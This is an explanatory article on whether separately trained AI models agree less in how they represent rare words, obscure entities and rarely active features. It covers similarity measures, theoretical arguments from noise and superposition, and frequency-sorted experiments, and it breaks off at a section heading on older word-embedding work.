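# Whether representational convergence between AI models weakens for rare concepts

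## How agreement between models is measured, and what counts as rare

Words, sentences or pictures that lie close together inside one AI model tend to lie close together inside another, even when the models were trained separately. Researchers call this representational convergence, and some conclude that the models share concepts. The evidence consists mostly of averages over many items, and most items in an ordinary sample of text or images are common. This leaves open whether the agreement extends to rare words, obscure people and places, and internal components that are rarely active.

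The question matters when two models have to rely on the same word. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI agents, programs in which a model acts on someone's behalf, already negotiate supplier contracts. *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (Осипов, 2026) reports that the AI Journey conference announced Russia's first cross-border deal between two agents, one Russian and one Indian, in November 2026. Suppose that a buyer's agent and a shipping firm's agent run on models from different developers, and they agree on a contract with a clause on demurrage, the charge for keeping a ship or container beyond the agreed time. The two models score 0.83 out of 1 on a published measure of similarity. Whether that score is a reason to think that both agents treat "demurrage" alike depends on how researchers compute it and on which items they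 use.

### Why researchers compare relations

A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers that a model produces internally for an input. A language model turns "cargo" into perhaps several thousand numbers, one for each artificial neuron in the layer the researcher reads. Lists from the same model are easy to compare. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the list for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from the one for "molasses".

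The lists of numbers can't be compared directly across models. The twelfth number in one model doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another, because the order of neurons is arbitrary, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes. Shuffling the neurons, or rotating the whole cloud of points, changes every list but leaves every distance between items the same. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives a small demonstration. When the same network was trained several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to two numbers, the digits landed in different places each time but the angles between them were preserved. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) uses this regularity to describe each item by its similarity to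 a fixed set of reference items, which let parts of separately trained networks work together without further training.

That result holds for networks with the same data and design choices. Models from different developers differ in both, and their internal relations agree only in part. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes how to measure the extent of this agreement in two steps. The first step is to measure how similar the items are to one another within each model, and the second is to compare the two models' patterns of similarity.

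### Neighbour overlap

The simplest comparison keeps only the closest relations. For each item, the researcher lists its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and its *k* nearest in model B, and counts how many names appear on both lists. Neighbour overlap (the literature also calls it mutual kNN) is the average share in common:

overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here *n* is the number of items, N_A(i) is the set of *k* items nearest to item *i* in model A, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for model B. An invented example with six words and *k* = 2 shows the arithmetic.

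| Word | Nearest two in model A | Nearest two in model B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | cargo, port | cargo, port | 1 |
| cargo | ship, port | ship, port | 1 |
| port | ship, cargo | ship, cargo | 1 |
| invoice | payment, demurrage | payment, demurrage | 1 |
| payment | invoice, demurrage | invoice, demurrage | 1 |
| demurrage | port, cargo | invoice, payment | 0 |

The average is 5/6, or 0.83, the score that the buyer's firm found encouraging. But the one word the clause depends on has an overlap of zero, because its neighbors are shipping words in model A and billing words in model B.

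Two unrelated models can share neighbours by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that such models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *k* is the number of neighbours compared and *n* is the number of items. This average is 0.4 for two neighbours among six words and about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. A raw score therefore means little without *k* and *n*.

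Researchers look up each item's neighbours in a set called the gallery, and the score depends as much on which items the gallery contains as on how many. In the table, "demurrage" counts as a neighbour of "invoice" in model A only because the six-word gallery contains nothing closer. If "receipt" and "bill" were added, "demurrage" would drop off the list. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, if *k* stays fixed while the gallery grows, each item's neighbours are closer to it and the score compares the models at a finer scale.

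### Centred kernel alignment

Neighbour overlap ignores everything beyond the *k*th neighbour. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to the comparison of neural networks, uses all the pairs. The researcher makes a table for each model showing how similar every item is to every other, with six rows and six columns for the words above. The researcher then centres each table by subtracting averages, so that a model doesn't score higher just because it represents all the items as similar. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that the score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each read as one long list of numbers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the centred tables are identical apart from scale. Rotating or uniformly stretching either model's space doesn't change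 the score.

CKA and neighbour overlap can give different results for the same two models. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, stretching all the distances in one model unevenly while keeping their order leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can lower CKA.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) set off the current debate with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposed that neural networks trained with different goals and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, so a vision model and a language model should end up modelling the same world as they improve. Huh and colleagues suggested three pressures towards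 convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best available representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which leaves them less room to differ.

In one experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve, and agreement was higher within the groups that solved more tasks. In the other experiment, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked how closely each image's ten nearest images matched its caption's ten nearest captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

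The scores were low. The image–text comparison reached about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours matched. Chance would give 0.01, or somewhat more because Huh and colleagues reported the best match over many pairs of layers, but the score is still far above that. They left open whether the 0.84 gap from a perfect score is noise or real disagreement.

They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because CKA also requires models to agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that agreement may not matter much. Gröger and colleagues have since argued that only the neighbourhoods converge, while Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether the wider layout does too.

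For rare concepts, the choice of test items matters more than the choice of formula. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis and thinks they are wrong, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions held very similar information by design. Phillip Isola, the senior author, replied in effect that science looks for universals and that cases of convergence explain more than cases without it. That is a fair reason to study the agreement, but it doesn't show where the agreement stops. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) observe in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that neither Huh and colleagues nor the work that followed examined the role of the test inputs. Nobody sorted the items by how common they were in either experiment.

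Even if two models' representations of "demurrage" scored as similar, the buyer's firm would still need to check whether the models answer questions about it in the same way. Klabunde and colleagues point out that seemingly similar representations can still produce different outputs. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add the philosophical point that similar internal patterns do not settle what any one internal state stands for, since that also depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Two models could both place "demurrage" near "freight" and "port" and still give different answers about who owes the charge when a strike closes the harbour.

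### Four meanings of rare

Researchers measure how rare a word is by counting how often it occurs in text. Bangachev and colleagues rank English words by their frequency in a corpus, a large collection of texts. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of how language models handle grammar with unusual vocabulary, uses the Zipf scale, on which each step down means a tenfold drop in frequency. Its counts come from an outside corpus, as is usual, because most developers keep their training data private. These counts can mislead when a word is rare in general English but common in one developer's training data, for example because the developer collected port regulations that use it.

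An obscure entity is a person, place, firm or work about which little text exists. Its name may still be common. The name John Smith appears countless times in the training data of every large model, but very little of that text is about a particular village councillor called John Smith. Because word counts can't show how obscure such an entity is, researchers use entity popularity instead, measured for example by the page views of a Wikipedia article or the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

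Rarity can also be measured inside a model, by how often a feature fires. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space that can often be interpreted as a concept. Researchers find features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break representations into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature's firing frequency is the share of text positions at which it is active. A feature can fire very rarely even when every word around it is common. For example, if a model had a feature for promises that the speaker then takes back, it would fire on ordinary phrases such as "on second thoughts".

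Finally, a common word can have a rare sense. "Material" mostly means cloth or stuff, but in a contract, a material breach is one serious enough to let the other side end the agreement. A study that ranks words by frequency will count "material" as common and miss the rare sense. This kind of rarity is probably more likely to mislead the two agents, because "demurrage" at least looks like a word to check.

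### The long tail

The long tail is the very large number of words, entities or facts that each appear rarely in training data. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the tenth about a tenth as often, and so on. In a billion words of text that followed the law exactly, with a vocabulary of 100,000, the most common word would occur about 83 million times and the least common about 830 times. The hundred most common words would make up 43% of the text, and the least common half of the vocabulary would make up less than 6%.

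Test words drawn at random from running text include very few rare words, while those drawn at random from the vocabulary list are mostly rare. Two researchers who sample in these different ways can therefore apply the same formula to the same two models and report quite different averages.

### What rare does not mean

Rarity is often correlated with other properties, and several studies that seem to bear on it measured one of those instead. Difficulty is the easiest to confuse with rarity, but common words can form a difficult sentence, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which most readers misunderstand at first, and a rare word like "demurrage" can have a one-line definition. Surprise is closely related to difficulty. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports how consistently groups of language models represent individual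 six-word sentences. The strongest independent predictor of consistency was how expected the sentence was, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after accounting for word frequency. The effect is small, but a study that ignores surprise can mistake its effect for that of rarity. The two are hard to separate in practice. In the *FreqBLiMP* tests, every base model assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

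Fine-grained distinctions don't necessarily involve rare concepts. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from the web, but near 0.10 among only the closest neighbours. These correlations are not on the same scale as neighbour overlap. The models agree on the broad layout, but much less on small differences between similar sentences. Those sentences may be common, just as "sofa" and "couch" are familiar words with only a fine distinction between them.

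Bangachev and colleagues separate words that models rarely saw in training from inputs unlike anything in the training data, which they treat as an extreme case where one can hardly expect any agreement. Wu and Khosla tested similar inputs using jabberwocky, sentences with English structure and made-up words, and agreement fell. Rare words differ from made-up ones because models have had a few examples to learn from, and two models may have learned different things from them.

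## Why theory predicts less agreement on rare concepts

The simplest reason to expect models to differ on rare concepts is that they learn them from few examples. One model may form its representation of "demurrage" from only ten passages, and another developer's model may learn the word from ten different ones. Two other reasons are that getting rare material right barely reduces a model's training loss, and that a network has limited room to store features. These explanations are easy to confuse because they all predict less agreement on rarer concepts, but they rest on different assumptions, some of which look doubtful for large language models.

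### Noise from few examples

Bangachev and colleagues give the first idea a precise form. They write a model's representation of an input X as

representation of X = A × (Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes X has. For "demurrage", the ones might mark "charge", "delay" and "shipping". Z is the signal that all models share, because it depends only on the input. M lists the weight that a particular model gives each attribute, and ⊙ means multiplying Z and M entry by entry. A is the model's dictionary, which holds one direction in its internal space for each attribute. M and A vary with a model's design and training, and Bangachev and colleagues call this variation bias. The last term, η, is noise, the error that comes from learning X from a limited number of examples.

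They expect the noise, like the error in an average, to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times X occurs in training. The variance of the noise therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Two models each estimate one quantity for every word, such as how closely the word relates to shipping. The true values have a variance of 1 across words. Each model's estimate also contains an error with a variance of 100/n, independent of the other model's error. The correlation between the two models' estimates is

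correlation = 1 / (1 + 100/n)

because the models share a variance of 1 out of a total of 1 + 100/n. The correlation is 0.99 for words that occur 10,000 times, 0.50 for words that occur 100 times and 0.09 for words that occur 10 times. Replacing the 100 with another number would shift the drop towards more common or rarer words without changing its shape.

Neighbour overlap need not fall at the same rate. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when bias and noise are small enough, an item's close neighbours are nearly the same as the items that share more than a threshold number of attributes with it. Two models can agree on which items pass that threshold even if they weight the attributes differently. Noise changes the neighbour list only when it pushes an item across the threshold.

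Errors also partly cancel when a representation contains many numbers. Suppose "demurrage" occurs 100 times and each of the 1,000 numbers in its representation contains as much noise as signal. The two models' numbers would then correlate at only 0.50. If both models place common words accurately, the error in the similarity between "demurrage" and any one common word is about 0.03, on a scale where a perfect match is 1. A model would still rank "freight", with a true similarity of 0.6, above "invoice", with 0.4, but it might swap two words at 0.60 and 0.61. The overlap could therefore stay high while the correlation halves, or it could drop early if many words are almost equally close to "demurrage".

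Expected agreement also depends on the gallery, the set of words searched for neighbours. For a word that occurs ten times, the same calculation gives an error of 0.10 in its similarity to a common word, but about 0.35 in its similarity to another word that occurs ten times. Agreement on a rare word's neighbours should therefore be higher when the gallery consists of common words than when it consists of other rare words.

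The proof about neighbours covers only items with small bias and noise, so it may not cover very rare words. If it doesn't, there is no guarantee that their neighbours match or that they differ.

Some indirect evidence supports the noise account. Bangachev and colleagues compared 30 sets of representations in 435 pairs and tested which model properties went with higher agreement. Pairs agreed more when both models had been trained on a lot of text. But pairs of recent models also agreed more, and recent models tend to differ from older ones in many ways besides the amount of data. The largest models tested had four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than today's leading models have.

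*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (Lobashev, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As the data grow, fewer settings of a model's parameters remain plausible, and sufficiently flexible models learn the same function. Lobashev also proves that models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn distinct representations, which diverge further with more data. The paper calls this the disunion theorem. On this account, more text about demurrage would bring two models' representations closer only if both models could represent its content.

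### Weak training pressure

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training minimises the model's average loss, measured in nats, so each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose two models make identical predictions except in one context per million, where their losses differ by 5 nats because, for example, one model gives the correct token a probability about 150 times lower than the other does. Averaged over all contexts, this difference adds only 0.000005 nats to the worse model's loss. Improving predictions by 0.001 nats in contexts that make up 1% of the text would lower the average loss by twice as much.

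The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one model's probabilities are from another's. If it averages D nats over all contexts, it can be as large as D/q in a context that makes up a share q of the text. With an average of 0.01 nats, the limit is 1 nat for a context that makes up 1% of the text and 10,000 nats for one that makes up a millionth, which is too high to constrain the models in practice.

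This argument is weaker than it looks, because a small share of a huge corpus can still contain many examples. In a training run of ten trillion tokens, a context that occurs once per million tokens appears ten million times. The model adjusts its parameters each time, and the context's rarity doesn't make the adjustment any smaller. The argument is stronger for contexts that appear only a few dozen times in the whole run, where the noise argument also applies.

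Even nearly identical predictions do not force two models to have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove this for a broad class of models that includes ordinary language models. Such a model turns each input x into a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible output y. It computes the probability of y from how well the two vectors line up:

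p(y given x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, their representations are the same apart from an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. Nielsen and colleagues showed that when the probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence, the representations need not be nearly the same, even allowing for such a transformation.

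An image classifier illustrates Nielsen and colleagues' construction. Its output vectors point in different directions around a circle, and each picture's vector lies closest to the output vector for its correct label. To build a second classifier, they swap some labels around the circle and move each group of pictures with its label. Trucks might now lie between cars and horses instead of between cars and ships. Both classifiers still choose the right labels and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Lengthening all the output vectors shrinks that remaining probability towards zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with it, but the pictures' vectors don't move. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while their measure of dissimilarity stayed above 0.999 out of a possible 1.

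They found a milder version of this in practice. Two training runs of the same image classifier reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were not nearly identical. The classifier also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, far fewer dimensions than a language model has. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

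The theorem establishes that such pairs of models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. It also isn't specific to rare concepts, since trucks and horses are everyday categories. It is relevant to rarity because KL divergence is insensitive to outputs with very low probability, and a rare word has very low probability in almost every context. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) explains that changes confined to such outputs can alter a model's geometry a great deal while barely affecting KL divergence.

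According to the same paper, the problem goes away if two models have similar logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, because their representations must then be similar too. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits if no probability falls below some floor τ, but the limit includes a multiplier of 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is too weak to be useful. In their experiments, image models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities by KL divergence lost much of the structure that encoded recognisable attributes, while those trained to match its logits kept more of it. This shows that the effect does arise in training, though imitating another model is different from learning independently.

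An added assumption can partly restore the link between models' predictions and their internals. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, prove that two language models with similar next-token probabilities must respond similarly to small changes in their inputs if neither model's responses change abruptly. They also measured how much attention 67 open models gave to each token in 850 documents. On average, a model's attention pattern correlated at 0.87 with the other models' consensus for the same document and at 0.02 with their consensus for a different one. This suggests that models agree closely on which words in a text matter, but it doesn't show that they agree on which words are alike. The averages also cover whole documents, which contain few rare words.

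### Limited room

A representation made of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably has many more features than that to represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this shortage in small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. After training, a network could leave a given feature out, represent it in a dimension of its own, or represent it along a direction that overlapped with those of other features, which is called superposition.

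Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that share its direction seem slightly active too. This does little harm if the features are seldom active together, so a network can store more features when all of them are rare. But it may not store a feature that is much rarer than the others. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to fit five features into two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, the others moved into its space. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed, and the network stopped representing that feature and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

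*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) repeated the exercise with 10,000 features. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, while sufficiently wide ones represented them all. The width at which this changes grows roughly as E × log(N/E), where N is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 50 of 10,000 features active at once, the formula gives a width of 265, up to a constant factor. When some features were more frequent than others, the network was more likely to represent the frequent ones, and the rarest were the last to be represented as the width grew. The frequent features also took up more of the space and had less interference.

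Two models that drop features strictly in order of frequency drop the same ones, so dropping rare features does not by itself make models disagree. But Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks dropped some features even when all were equally frequent. Two networks that started from different random numbers could easily have kept different features. If so, disagreement should peak among features near the frequency cutoff, where there is room for some but not all. Both models would keep features far more common than that and drop those far rarer. This is still a conjecture, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare what separate training runs kept.

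Large language models may drop few features, if any. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output layers of four families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. They concluded that the models represent all their tokens with overlapping directions. In their toy version of this regime, the rarer features overlapped more with others. So rare features, at least when they are tokens, are more likely to share directions than to be missing.

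By a geometric limit that Liu, Liu and Gore use, a space of width m can hold at most about m²/2 evenly spread directions, or 8.4 million when m is 4,096. That is more than enough for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but it may not be enough for concepts, which could include every person, port and contract term that a model has read about. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, stresses that the boundaries between keeping, sharing and dropping features depend on how the features are distributed and on what the network is trained to do.

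When features share directions, similarity scores can also be low for models that represent the same things. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derived the CKA score for two networks that contain the same features but compress them in independent, random ways. If there are many more features than dimensions, CKA is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Two networks that each compress the same 10,000 features into 1,000 dimensions would score only about 0.1. In simulations, networks that shared only some features could outscore networks that shared all of them, if the second group compressed its features more. As long as few features are active at a time, a decoder can still recover them, and comparing the recovered features brought agreement back to nearly 1.

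Separately trained networks probably don't pack their features in completely unrelated ways, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, a low score on rare concepts could mean either that one model lacks the concepts or that both models have them but pack their features differently.

### Why models might agree anyway

The toy correlation assumed that the two models make independent errors, which is unrealistic for models that learn from many of the same web pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) lists Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo as models that share training sources, including Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages), books and Wikipedia. If only ten web pages explain a term and both developers collected all ten, both models learn the same mistakes from them.

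If a share s of the noise variance is common to both models, the toy correlation becomes

correlation = (1 + s × 100/n) / (1 + 100/n)

The table compares independent errors with the case where s is 80%. The last column shows the correlation between either model's estimates and the true values. This correlation doesn't depend on s.

| Occurrences in training (n) | Models agree, independent noise | Models agree, 80% of noise shared | Either model with the truth |
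|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

With 80% of the noise shared, agreement never falls below 0.80, no matter how rare the word is. Shared noise largely removes the drop in agreement that the noise argument predicts, but it doesn't make the models more accurate. At ten occurrences, the models correlate with each other at 0.82 and with the truth at only 0.30. The buyer's agent and the shipping firm's agent could therefore share nearly the same wrong idea of demurrage.

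The 80% is invented, but experiments suggest that shared data matter. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small image and text models and controlled how many training examples each pair had in common. In nearly all their experiments, pairs with more overlap had more similar representations. They averaged over test items of all frequencies, so their results don't show whether overlap matters more for rare ones. Developers' training text might overlap less for rare concepts than for common ones, for instance if a technical term appears mostly in documents that only one developer has licensed.

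Rare concepts may also consist of common parts. In the model of Bangachev and colleagues, a concept is a combination of attributes, and twenty yes-or-no attributes can distinguish a million concepts. If two models already have accurate directions for "charge", "delay" and "shipping", a single clear definition might be enough for both to place "demurrage" correctly. This would also weaken the capacity argument, since a concept made of existing parts needs no direction of its own. Bangachev and colleagues found some support for shared parts. Features from sparse autoencoders usually agreed better across models than the original representations did, especially between image and text models. However, they discarded features active on fewer than 0.001% of items as probable noise, so the result excludes the rarest features.

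Common parts help only with concepts that follow from them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model has to learn from observation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. A model might infer roughly what demurrage is from what it has learned about shipping and penalties, but it can't infer that a particular port allows five free days before the charge begins. When two models have to guess such a fact, there is no reason to expect the same guess unless they learned from the same text.

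### What would count against each argument

Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more on frequent English words, but all three arguments predict this. To tell the arguments apart, researchers would have to separately vary the number of examples of a concept, their share of the training text and the size of the network.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to insert an invented term into training data. Suppose researchers put the same 1,000 passages about it into a corpus of one billion tokens and into another of 100 billion, then train several models on each. If noise limits agreement, the models should agree on the term about equally well in both cases, because they had equally many examples. If the cause is weak training pressure or limited room, agreement should be lower with the larger corpus, where the term's share of the text is a hundred times smaller.

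Researchers could also count each of those passages ten times in the loss, which would increase the training pressure without adding new information. If agreement didn't improve, that would be evidence against weak training pressure as the explanation.

The natural way to test the limited-room explanation is to make the network wider, which should narrow the gap in agreement between rare and common concepts. If the gap stayed the same, that would cast doubt on the explanation. A general rise in agreement wouldn't settle the matter, because it has another possible cause. According to Bangachev and colleagues, extra dimensions let a model keep all its attributes further apart, which reduces bias for common words too. Researchers would also have to recover the features before comparing them, or they might mistake looser packing for newly shared concepts.

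An experiment could test for shared noise by having two models learn a term either from the same passages or from different ones. If shared noise matters, models that learn from the same passages should agree more, especially on the rarest terms, and make the same mistakes. If the choice of passages makes no difference, errors from small samples are unlikely to drive either agreement or disagreement.

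If models represent rare concepts through common attributes, they should agree more on some rare terms than on others that are equally frequent. For example, if "demurrage" and the name of an obscure shipowner each occur fifty times, two models should agree more on "demurrage", because they can build its meaning from familiar concepts but can learn about the shipowner only from those fifty mentions.

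## Comparisons of models on words and facts sorted by frequency

In the most direct test of whether models agree less on rarer words, Bangachev and colleagues sorted English words by frequency and compared models on successive sections of the list. Agreement fell steadily as the words became less common. But even the least common words tested were ordinary vocabulary, probably far more frequent than "demurrage", so the result doesn't show how far the decline continues.

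Since 2018, studies of older word embeddings have measured how much a word's neighbours change when researchers repeat the same training. They disagree about how much this change depends on the word's frequency. A study of factual relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, found that models tend to encode a relation in a simple form once its pairs appear often enough in the training data, and that the required frequency differs between models.

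### English words in order of frequency

Bangachev and colleagues took their words from wordfreq, a software library that estimates how often each word occurs in English. They first compared models on the 500 most common words, then moved this window down the frequency ranking 250 places at a time, so consecutive windows shared half their words. Within each window they measured neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. Unrelated models would score about 0.02, since each word has 499 possible neighbours.

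In the main comparison, the researchers paired six language models with six text-embedding models, which developers train to turn text into one list of numbers, usually for search. The language models were two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. A language model produces a list of numbers for every token at every layer, so the researchers gave each model every word on its own, took the lists from the middle layer and averaged them over the word's tokens.

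Across the 36 pairs, overlap ranged from about 0.10 to 0.35. It fell consistently as the words became less frequent, and it fell in a regular way. If *f* is the average frequency of the words in a window, as a share of running text, the results for each pair lay close to a straight line:

overlap ≈ a − b × (1/√f)

The constants a and b differ from pair to pair. Bangachev and colleagues had expected this form because sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Even the pairs with the steepest slopes, around 0.00075, lost only about one of their ten neighbours as 1/√f rose from about 25 to about 150.

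Rarer words tend to be longer, and models split long words into several tokens, which could lower agreement regardless of how often a model has seen the word. Bangachev and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only words that every model reads as a single token. They also repeated it with one part of speech at a time, because the most common English words include many pronouns and prepositions, while the windows of rarer words contain more nouns, verbs and adjectives. In both checks, agreement still fell as words became rarer. The single-token check would be hard to extend to the long tail, though, since models probably split most rare technical terms.

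The pattern also held for most other similarity measures, including CKA and neighbour overlap with 100 neighbours instead of ten. The exception was SVCCA-10, which compares only the ten directions along which each model's representations vary most. Ten directions probably capture only broad distinctions between words, and the models' representations of those distinctions may match equally well at any frequency in this range.

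The trend was weaker between two language models or two text-embedding models, although it remained strong when measured by overlap with ten neighbours. The comparison between language models is closest to the case of the buyer's agent and the shipping firm's agent. Shared training data might explain the weaker trend, since agreement would fall more slowly if both models made the same errors.

In these same-type comparisons, Bangachev and colleagues left out pairs from the same family, such as the two Llama models. Such models learn from similar data, and developers often train the smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones, so their noise is highly correlated and the trend is hard to interpret. Leaving them out was sensible for testing the noise account, but the results therefore don't show how well models from the same family agree on rarer words. The main comparison still included some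 related models, because developers built F2LLM, one of the text-embedding families, on Qwen3.

### How far down the list the result reaches

At the rare end of the experiment, 1/√f was about 150, or 44 uses per million words. If English followed Zipf's law exactly and had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the 1,900th most common word would have roughly this frequency.

The table converts between the two scales. Its last column shows the overlap between two invented models. The overlap starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.0005 per unit, which is within the range of the published results. Only the first four rows lie within the frequencies that Bangachev and colleagues tested.

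| Average uses per million words | 1/√f | Overlap on the example line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 44 | 150 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1,000 | −0.24 |

Overlap can't be negative, and even unrelated models score 0.02, so the line has to flatten before word frequency drops to four per million. "Demurrage" is probably rarer than that. The experiment can't show whether agreement on words this rare levels off well above chance or falls close to it.

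The good fit is also weak evidence for the square root in particular. Under Zipf's law, the tested range would contain only about eight windows, and across them 1/√f is almost linear in the logarithm of *f*, with a correlation of about 0.97 in absolute value. Agreement that declined with the logarithm would therefore have looked nearly as straight. The difference matters a lot for rare words, because with a logarithmic decline the example pair would still score about 0.12 at one use per million, six times the chance level.

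The amount of training data raises a harder problem for the noise explanation. The Llama 3.2 models were trained on about nine trillion tokens, so a word with 44 uses per million would appear hundreds of millions of times in their training data. It would appear two or three million times even in the smallest language-only training set in the comparison, the 60 billion tokens used for one of the Nomic embedding models. Errors from small samples should be tiny at these counts. In the toy case where each model's error has a variance of 100/*n*, the correlation between models is already 0.99 at 10,000 occurrences. If the constant were large enough for noise to matter at 100 million occurrences, there would be almost no correlation between models for words that occur 10,000 times, which is hard to believe.

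Later training examples may partly overwrite what a model learned from earlier ones, so the effective number of examples could be much smaller than the count. Alternatively, something else that varies with frequency may lower agreement.

One possible explanation for lower overlap in later windows is the limited set of possible neighbours. Each word could be matched only with the other 499 words in its window, and a window containing "tennis" might contain neither "racket" nor "court". If a word has no close relatives in its window, its ten nearest neighbours are only weakly related to it, and small differences between the models determine which words those are. If words in later windows have fewer close relatives there, overlap would fall even if both models represented every word precisely. Researchers could test this by looking up every word's neighbours in one fixed list.

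The experiment is also limited because it tests words without context. Wu and Khosla found that language models agreed less on shuffled lists of content words than on the sentences the words came from, so tests on isolated words may understate how well models agree on words in use. Without context, a model also can't tell which sense of a word is meant, so the experiment can't show whether two models both recognise the contractual sense of "material". Context might help most with rare words, because a sentence about ships and delays gives strong clues to the meaning of "demurrage". In that case, the gap in agreement between common and rare words would be smaller in practice than in the experiment.

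The use of outside frequency counts is less of a worry. In the *FreqBLiMP* tests, the probabilities that each base model gave to sentences had a rank correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with such counts, which suggests that the counts are a good guide to what models were trained on.

Size may matter more, since none of the models had more than four billion parameters. Within a family, the correlation between frequency and agreement was typically stronger for the larger model. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that larger models have less bias, so noise accounts for more of the differences. This finding doesn't support the idea that limited capacity causes the gap, since a larger network should then narrow it. But it doesn't refute the idea either, because the correlation can be stronger if the points lie closer to the line, even when the line is no steeper.

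### The older dispute about word embeddings

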